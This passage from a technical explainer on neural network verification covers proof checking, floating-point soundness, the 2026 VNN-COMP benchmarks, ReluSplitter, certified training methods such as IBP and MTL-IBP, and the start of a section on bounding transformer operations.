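Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong because of rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and a large network requires millions of additions and multiplications. If a verifier calculates that the right class leads by at least 0.000001, the accumulated rounding error could exceed that. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For their competition entries, they chose a machine of that kind in 2025 and one with a graphics processor in 2026.

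A verifier can also produce a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to do this for verifiers that combine linear programming with splitting. The proof is a copy of the search tree. At each split, the checker confirms that the two branches cover both states of the neuron. At the end of each branch, the proof must include evidence that no counterexample is left.

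This evidence is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. For example, a proof that the toy network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 includes the branch where both neurons are on, so y − 2·x1 = 0. A counterexample would need y > 2.5, while x1 is at most 1. Subtracting twice the limit on x1 from the limit on y gives

0 = y − 2·x1 > 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

which is impossible. A result known as the Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, so a checker avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding has spoiled the proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning, even if the property is in fact true.

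The checker could contain mistakes, but it is small enough to verify. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra to write a checker for Marabou's proofs. Imandra can also prove properties of the programs written in it.

The main obstacle is size, because a proof grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. Each branch's list contains one multiplier for every equation in the linear program. Marabou's encoding has one equation for each neuron's weighted sum and another for each ReLU, which makes 605 for an ACAS Xu network. At eight bytes per number, a tree with 1,240 splits, the average Reluplex needed for property 3, would take about 6 MB. The same calculation gives about 80 GB for an image classifier with 50,000 ReLUs and a search with 100,000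 branches. These rough figures assume the lists are stored in full, though many of the entries may be zero.

The proof must also justify any bounds that the verifier deduced from the ReLUs. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. Each such deduction, called a lemma, needs its own list of multipliers. Verifiers record lemmas as they find them, without knowing which ones the final proof will use. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They then look for dependencies that a proof can do without, which makes more lemmas unnecessary. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The number of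 branches stayed the same, so the exponential worst case remains.

Bound propagation may shorten the evidence needed for each branch. Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so a verifier could record its final choices and a checker could repeat the calculation with exact fractions. The checker would still have to go through every branch and confirm the bounds on the inner neurons.

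### The network that actually runs

A checked proof still applies to the network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic. The deployed program rounds its results, so mathematically equivalent orders of operations can give different answers. For example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 100,000,000 + 1 to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

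In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to attack verifiers, building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including methods that correctly bound the exact output despite their own rounding errors. In an ordinary network, which has no such detector, rounding will usually matter only when a property barely holds, but a buyer cannot assume that a network from an untrusted supplier is ordinary. Szász and colleagues argue that covering every way the deployed network might compute its output is much harder than bounding the exact output.

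Verifying the program's code directly would account for its number formats and order of operations. General software verifiers can do this in principle, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they do not scale well to large networks. Practitioners therefore often go back to models with exact arithmetic, or give up on proofs and test the code.

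## A 138-million-parameter network and a 275-parameter one: what size predicts

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition go against the expectation that networks with more parameters are harder to verify. The largest network there was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. LSNC-ReLU, a drone-control benchmark, uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 of its instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any properties, though PyRAT found eight counterexamples and NNV found nine.

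### What the two benchmarks ask

VGG16 takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Some of its specifications let a single pixel change, and others let every value change. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many specifications are of each kind. When only one pixel changes, it can affect at most 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons, because each neuron takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and there are 64 neurons for each position. Across all layers of the standard VGG16 design, that pixel can affect at most about 420,000 neurons, or 3% of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. The others keep fixed values, so a verifier can compute their states exactly.

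Small perturbations cannot be the whole explanation, since α,β-CROWN also proved the properties that let every value change. However, the competition report does not give the epsilon for those properties, and it may be very small.

LSNC-ReLU concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe its state: two for position, one for tilt, and three for how fast these change. A Lyapunov function gives each state a value, somewhat like energy, which should fall at every step until the drone reaches its target. The benchmark combines the controller, the Lyapunov function and a small ReLU network that approximates the drone's motion. Each instance covers a ring of states whose Lyapunov values lie between two limits. The report does not give the rings' width, but each ring includes states on every side of the target, whereas an image specification usually covers only the neighbourhood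 of one point. The margin by which the value falls can also be thin near the target, where it has little left to fall.

Missing features in the tools probably explain some of the VGG16 results but not the LSNC-ReLU ones. VGG16 has max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and did not enter. SobolBox cannot handle more than 21,201 varying inputs. ACT, nnenum, NNV, n2v and SuperSimple entered but solved nothing. The only non-linear operation in LSNC-ReLU is the ReLU, and PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples, so they could evidently run the network.

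The time limits also differed, averaging 20 minutes per instance for VGG16 and 27 seconds for LSNC-ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU, so α,β-CROWN's good performance on it is unsurprising.

### Size and success across the competition

The table orders nine benchmarks by the size of their largest network. The effective input dimension is roughly the number of input values that can vary, and the time limits are averages.

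| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Time limit (seconds) | Best share solved | Tools that solved at least half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 27 | 100% | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 100% | 11 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 84.4% | 9 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100 | 100% | 10 |
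| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 89.0% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 80.0% | 6 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 600 | 100% | 9 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 1,030 | 95.2% | 6 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 | 100% | 4 |

The share of instances solved shows no clear trend with the number of parameters. But the three benchmarks with the largest networks also had the longest time limits, which hides some of the effect of size. The share solved also depends on how the benchmark creators chose the instances. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude most of the easy instances, whereas TLL Verify Bench uses randomly chosen output limits, some of which are easy to prove.

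Parameter counts can mislead in other ways. Each TLL network has several separate computation paths, which the benchmark's creator stacked into one fully connected network that more tools could read, so many of its weights are zero. In VGG16, a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs accounts for 103 million of the 138 million parameters.

Effective input dimension doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. MetaRoom, a benchmark for recognising objects from a moving camera, has 5,376 varying inputs, and three tools solved 99% of it. Its camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so each pixel can change only slightly. Another benchmark attaches a digit classifier to a network that distorts images. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for it, but the specification fixes 784 of them, which are the pixels of the original image. Only eight can vary, and six tools solved every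 instance.

Comparisons within a benchmark avoid some of these problems. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same number of parameters, ReLUs and inputs, and property 1 gives them all the same input range. Yet nnenum took 1 second to prove the property for one network and 78 seconds for another. PyRAT's times ranged only from 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, so the spread also depends on the method.

Verification time can vary widely from image to image even on the same network, and parameter count cannot explain that variation. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers, with a fixed epsilon for each classifier. For every classifier, it settled some images in under 10 seconds and had no answer for others after 1,000 seconds.

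### Making a network harder without changing its function

Li and Nguyen tested the effect of undecided neurons directly in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025). Their tool, ReluSplitter, replaces a neuron that is always on with three neurons that together compute the same output.

In their example, the original neuron computes ReLU(z), where z = x1 + x2 + 1. The specification allows x1 from 1 to 4 and x2 from 1 to 2, so z lies between 3 and 7 and the neuron is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and builds

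a = ReLU(z − 4.5)
b = ReLU(4.5 − z)
c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is 7, then a is 2.5 and b is 0, so c is 7. If z is 3, then a is 0 and b is 1.5, so c is 3. Because a − b always equals z − 4.5, c equals the original output for every input. But the value going into a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the value going into b ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are undecided. This raises the number of undecided neurons in the example network from two to four, and the worst case from four patterns to 16.

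Many of these patterns never occur, since a and b cannot both be on. A verifier that encloses each neuron in a separate triangle does not account for this constraint. When z is 4.5, both neurons output 0, but each triangle allows anything up to about 0.94. The verifier can therefore only place c between 3.56 and 5.44, although it is exactly 4.5.

The rewritten network is also larger, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but different weights. In place of a and b, it has two neurons that compute, for example, ReLU(0.3z) and ReLU(0.7z), which add up to ReLU(z). If the original neuron is always on, so are these two. The control therefore has the same size as the rewritten network and computes the same function, but adds no undecided neurons.

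Splitting 100 neurons in the first layer of a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons would add about 170,000 parameters to the original 269,000, in both the rewritten network and the control.

Li and Nguyen started from instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and tripled the time limit for the new versions. This table gives running times as multiples of the original time:

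| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 57 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20 |
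| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 55 |
| Oval21, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 26 |
| Oval21, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 46 |
| SRI ResNet, residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186 |
| SRI ResNet, residual | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 79 |

In most rows the control took about as long as the original, while the rewritten network took several times longer on average. So the undecided neurons caused most of the slowdown, not the extra parameters.

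The medians are much lower than the means because many instances were trivial, and loading the software took most of the time on those. On harder instances the slowdown was often larger than the table can show, because runs stopped at the time limit. Li and Nguyen reran 55 rewritten image instances that had timed out, this time allowing 20 minutes for each, and the verifiers solved only seven.

Two results fit less well. α,β-CROWN took four times as long on the SRI ResNet controls as on the originals, and it timed out on some controls even though it quickly solved both the original and rewritten versions. Li and Nguyen do not explain this. α,β-CROWN also did not slow down at all on ACAS Xu, possibly because a verifier can split the five inputs there and never needs to split the new neurons.

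The best tools can now handle much of this added difficulty. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of the ReluSplitter benchmark, while NeuralSAT and ACT solved 90% and PyRAT 78%. A verifier could also remove the difficulty entirely by finding such pairs of neurons and merging them back, but a shortcut this easy is unlikely to exist for trained networks.

### Time per case and number of cases

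These results suggest splitting the running time into two factors:

running time ≈ number of cases × time per case

A case is one branch of the search, for which the verifier computes a bound. The number of parameters mostly affects the time per case, because computing a bound means multiplying by the network's weights. The number of undecided neurons, the input dimension and the margin by which the property holds affect how many cases there are.

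The number of parameters is only a rough guide even to the time per case, because convolutional layers reuse their weights across the image. VGG16's second layer has about 37,000 parameters, but one run of the network uses each weight 50,176 times, for a total of 1.85 billion multiplications. The layer with 103 million parameters uses each weight once, so it needs 18 times fewer multiplications. Storing all of VGG16's parameters takes about 0.55 GB at four bytes each, which fits easily on the competition's graphics cards. Bounds on millions of neurons can take far more memory, and memory limits also matter for transformers.

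Verifying even a tiny network can involve millions of sub-problems. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects published results, covers an older relative of LSNC-ReLU. It lists 142 million sub-problems for α,β-CROWN to prove 40 properties, or about 3.6 million per property. With the most thorough form of clipping, which removes parts of the input set that a bound has already settled, the total fell to 5.3 million. The listed time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, so each remaining sub-problem must have taken longer on average, presumably because clipping itself takes time. These figures are second-hand, but they show why the number of sub-problems and the time per sub-problem should be considered separately.

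The margin alone can affect how hard a property is to prove. With the toy network and its inputs unchanged, interval bounds prove y ≤ 4 without a search but need three cases to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Input dimension has a more limited effect, mainly on whether a verifier can split the input set instead of the neurons. If the bounds already settle nearly everything, as on MetaRoom and MalBeWare, having many inputs makes verification only slightly harder.

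VGG16 fits this account but is not a strong test of it. If the bounds leave few cases to check, a verifier has time for a slow calculation on each one, especially with 20 minutes available. SuperSimple proved none of the properties, but as with CIFAR-100, the reason could be either its lack of splitting or its slower hardware.

The two factors are related in practice. A larger network usually has more ReLUs, and for the same epsilon more of them are likely to be undecided, so widening an image classifier can increase the number of timeouts. Parameter count may give a reasonable first estimate of verification difficulty when comparing similar networks on similar specifications, but it gives a poor one when comparing a drone controller with a photo classifier.

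### Shrinking the network before checking it

If many neurons' outputs barely change within the input set, a verifier can remove those neurons before doing the slow calculations. Ladner and Althoff (2023) do this in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* while keeping the proof valid for the original network.

Suppose one neuron's output always lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and another's between 0.48 and 0.52, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.46 and 0.54. The method deletes both neurons and adds that range to the next neuron's bias, so a bias of 0.1 becomes the range 0.56 to 0.64. The smaller network is a relaxation of the original, so any property proved for it also holds for the original.

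If the proof fails, the added ranges may be too wide, so the method removes fewer neurons and tries again, returning to the original network if necessary. It finds the neurons to remove with a quick interval calculation one layer ahead, which avoids running the slower analysis on the full layer. A reduced network is valid only for the input set it was built for and its subsets, so a verifier that splits the input set can reuse it.

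Ladner and Althoff's method kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons on average in digit classifiers with two, four or six layers of 256 neurons, with epsilon at 0.01. They could still verify all the images they tested, and they report that verification time fell to a similar degree. They note that an earlier method, which grouped neurons that behaved alike on a data set, had to keep 80% to 90% of the neurons when it needed to guarantee a bound on the error.

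The savings shrink as the input set grows. In another digit classifier, with six layers of 200 ReLUs, the method allowed outputs to vary by up to 0.01 around a fixed value:

| Epsilon | Neurons remaining | Images verified, relative to the full network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 55% | 100% |

Allowing outputs to vary by 0.1 removed hardly any more neurons at an epsilon of 0.005, but the share of images verified dropped to 76%.

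Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter, at 0.0001, also left the share of remaining neurons almost unchanged. In ReLU networks like this one, the method removes only neurons whose output stays close to zero, so nearly all the removed neurons must have been off, or almost off, for every allowed input. Neurons that are always off create no extra cases. The reduction therefore reduces the computation needed for each bound but leaves most of the undecided neurons in the network.

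## Networks trained to be verifiable, and what widening them costs

Training can reduce the number of undecided neurons because many different sets of weights classify images about equally well, and some make the network much easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues therefore proposed training networks to be easier to verify. They expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

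### Penalising undecided neurons

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network classifies the training images badly. Xiao and colleagues add a term to the loss for each ReLU, computed from the lower bound l and the upper bound u on its input:

penalty = −tanh(1 + l × u)

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. An undecided neuron with bounds of −2 and 2 adds about 1 to the loss, while a neuron that is always on, with bounds of 1 and 3, subtracts about 1. Counting the undecided neurons would not work, because the count changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move the weights. A neuron only has to be decided near each training image, and it can be on near one image and off near another, so the network as a whole stays non-linear.

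Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with epsilon at 0.1, using a mixed-integer program as the verifier. They began with adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered. The verifier could prove only 19 of the first 100 test images robust, even with an hour for each. Setting many weights to zero raised the share to 89%, with two minutes per image. Removing some ReLUs as well raised it to 91.6%, with an average time of 6.4 seconds. Adding the penalty raised it to 94.3% and cut the average time to half a second.

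### Training on interval bounds

This penalty makes a network easier to verify, but adversarial training still had to make it robust. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains the network on the bounds that a verifier would use in a proof. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, process each training image as follows:

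1. They take the box of all images within epsilon of the original.
2. They pass the box through the network to get interval bounds on the score of each class.
3. They build a set of worst-case scores from the lower bound for the right class and the upper bound for every other class.
4. They compute the usual classification loss twice, once on the network's actual scores and once on the worst-case scores.
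5. They adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two:

loss = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss)

Suppose a network with two classes gives the right class a score of 3 and the other a score of 1. The ordinary loss is then 0.13. If the right class's score can lie anywhere between 2.2 and 3.8 and the other's between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst-case scores are 2.2 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.40. The ranges do not overlap, so the network is certainly robust at this image, but training can still reduce the loss by moving the ranges further apart or narrowing them.

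Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with epsilon at zero and raise it gradually. They also started with κ at 1, which is ordinary training, and lowered it to ½. The bounds are quick to compute. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method with more elaborate bounds.

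Interval bounds are very loose for most networks, but training with interval bound propagation (IBP) adapts the weights so that the bounds become tighter. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, interval bounds failed to certify 68.4% of the test images for an IBP-trained network with epsilon at 8/255 (eight steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale). A far slower mixed-integer solver still failed on 68.0%. The difference was larger at 2/255, where interval bounds failed on 55.9% and the solver on 50.0%.

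The toy network suggests how training can adapt weights to tighten interval bounds. Its interval bound of 4 is twice the true maximum. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) has the same maximum of 2, but its interval bound is exact because each neuron has its own input. IBP training penalises weights whose effects would cancel out. This probably makes some useful functions harder to learn.

### Why looser bounds can train better

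CROWN's bounds are much tighter than intervals, so one might expect them to be better for training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite when they trained the same MNIST network with different kinds of bounds and epsilon at 0.3:

| Bounds used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
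| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for undecided ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, CROWN at the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by how many images each method could certify across a range of epsilons.

hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, so it can certify any network that IBP can, and its best possible result is at least as good as IBP's. The problem must therefore lie in finding the right weights.

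One of the two reasons Jovanović and colleagues propose is that the loss can jump. For an undecided neuron, the version of CROWN they tested uses the lower line a = 0 if −l is at least as large as u, and a = z otherwise. If a small change in the weights moves the bounds from −1 and 0.99 to −0.99 and 1, the slope of that line switches from 0 to 1, and the loss may jump too. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which can't be used to predict a jump. hBox and CROWN-IBP have the same problem.

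The other reason is sensitivity. The slope of DeepZ's lines, u/(u − l), changes smoothly, but it makes the loss a complicated function of the weights that is hard to minimise. Interval bounds avoid both problems. This explanation fits the results, but the properties are hard to test separately. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds to improve one, they often made another worse.

### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

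IBP training guards against score combinations that the bounds allow but the network may never produce. Adversarial training has the opposite weakness, since an attack may miss the worst input. The true worst-case loss lies between the two losses. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply mix them, in a method they call MTL-IBP:

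loss = (1 − w) × (loss on the attacked image) + w × (worst-case loss from interval bounds)

Setting w to 0 gives adversarial training, which produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Setting w to 1 gives IBP training, which produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. SABR, an older method, achieves a similar mixture by computing interval bounds for a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole input set.

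De Palma and colleagues found that choosing w to bring the mixture closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better trade-off. The best w also depends on the verifier, because a stronger verifier can handle a network with loose interval bounds.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists results that show how much a strong verifier can add. For De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.4% with an incomplete method and 63.2% with a complete verifier. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%, so the complete verifier added less than one percentage point.

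### Doubling the width

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six image classifiers behind the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. They form three pairs, each with a normal and a wide version of CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Kaulen and colleagues list twice as many filters in every convolutional layer of the wide version. On CIFAR-10, the extra filters raise the number of ReLUs from about 230,000 to 459,000 and parameters from about 17 million to 35 million.

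In the runs mentioned earlier, Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues report these results, from which the last column follows:

| Data set and epsilon | Width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range of true robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
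| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure, so it is a lower bound on the share of images at which the network is robust. If the network were robust at every image that timed out, that share would equal the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

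At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the two ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust. The timeouts presumably all involve correctly classified images, since a misclassified image needs no search. If so, the correctly classified images for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample made up 10.9% of the whole test set for the normal network and 10.8% for the wide one. The wide network's lower certified accuracy therefore came from additional timeouts rather than more counterexamples.

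One would expect doubling the number of ReLUs to cause more timeouts. At 8/255, where a complete search adds little to the bounds, width barely changed the number of timeouts.

Width may not be the only cause. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether the two networks in each pair were trained with the same settings, and a smaller w would also tend to raise standard accuracy and make verification harder.

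Kaulen and colleagues compared several widths and depths in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuning the settings for each. The wide CNN-7 did very well overall, but with SABR the normal-width version produced more than half of the best trade-offs, especially those with high certified accuracy. They warn that the shorter time limit of 300 seconds may have favoured smaller networks. With SABR, verification took longer on average for the wide version than for a narrow one with a quarter as many filters per layer (21 seconds against 14), but with MTL-IBP it took slightly less time (14 against 17). These averages cover networks with different accuracies, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of width.

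For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out. It had timed out on only 5% of the images in the full test sets, so the benchmark is much harder than a random sample. The time limits averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (63.3%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

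### Comparing whole trade-offs

Each training method can produce a range of networks, from accurate ones that can be verified on few inputs to less accurate ones that can be verified on many. Researchers have usually published one network per method, so a method could look better just because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it more carefully. Kaulen and colleagues argue for comparing Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network from that method beats on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other.

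To find these fronts, they gave each method 300 training runs per data set and epsilon, with an optimisation program choosing the settings. They ranked the networks using quick bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best ones. This table compares some of their networks with those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that had already tuned the methods systematically. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

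| Data set and epsilon | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 76.3%, 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0%, 27.7% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained almost nine points of standard accuracy from better settings alone, so some of the apparent progress since then reflects poor tuning of older methods. At the smaller epsilons, SABR was generally best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images at that epsilon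 in 2018, and the best network in Kaulen's benchmark reaches 35.5%. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 50.0% to 66.0%.

Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field, to allow comparison with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate images instead, nearly all the results were worse.

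They also question the use of very long time limits. Reducing the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds hardly changed which networks were on the front, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer searches to certify a few more images.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

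Ordinary training has produced CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 95% accuracy for about a decade, and the best exceed 99%. The most accurate networks in Kaulen's benchmark reach 85.4% at an epsilon of 2/255 and 57.7% at 8/255. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten points at the smaller epsilon and almost 40 at the larger one, though part of the difference may arise because the best ordinary classifiers are much larger and are trained on additional data.

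Some researchers think that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, because the most accurate ones rely on many weak clues that a small perturbation can reverse. But Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much further apart than twice the usual epsilons. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on those images, though training may not find one that also works on new images.

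Results on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a data set with 1,000 classes, suggest that much of the loss comes from the training method. Gowal and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three ways, with epsilon at 1/255:

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack | Share not certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 100% | – |
| Adversarial | 51.5% | 70.0% | – |
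| IBP | 84.0% | 90.9% | 93.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than three points, while IBP lowered it by 35. The IBP network could be proved robust on 6% of the images, but it did worse than the adversarially trained network under the attacks tried. A stronger attack might have narrowed that gap. These results are from 2018, and later methods have improved on IBP, but they show that training a network to be provably robust can reduce its accuracy much more than training it to resist attacks.

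In theory, networks that can be certified with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved this in 2020, a result that Jovanović and colleagues cite. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network would be small enough to use or that training would find it. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reached about 98.5% standard accuracy and 94% certified accuracy. They suspect that training based on interval bounds has reached its limit on this task, which leaves open whether a different method could do better.

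## Transformers and language models

The methods in the previous sections rely on ReLUs, which have only two straight pieces each. Language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and many of the functions they compute are curved, so fixing an activation pattern doesn't reduce verification to a linear program. Verifiers have to bound the curves between straight lines or planes and, where these bounds are too loose, split ranges of values instead of on/off states.

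### What a transformer computes

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers.

In every layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's numbers by three tables of weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value (each a list of numbers). To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it can see. Apart from a scaling constant, the calculation is

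score = the products of matching query and key entries, added up
weight = e^score / (the sum of e^score over all visible tokens)
result = the average of the tokens' values, using these weights

The softmax function produces the attention weights. Each layer usually runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately, often with GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a similar range by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

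Attention scores cause a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have, because computing them requires multiplying uncertain values by each other rather than only by fixed weights. With 20 tokens and 512 numbers per token, the scores in one layer require 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 such products.

### Bounding a curve and a product

Two straight lines can bound a single curve, much as they can bound a ReLU. For s between 0 and 1, e^s lies below the line 1 + 1.72s, which joins the ends of the curve, and above the line 1.65s + 0.82, which almost touches it in the middle. The upper line is at most about 0.21 above the curve. Splitting the range at ½ and drawing a new upper line for each half reduces this maximum gap to less than 0.07.

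Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give the corresponding bounds for a product. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between 1 and 3. Then q − 1 is never negative and k − 3 is never positive, so

(q − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, and therefore q·k ≤ 3q + k − 3

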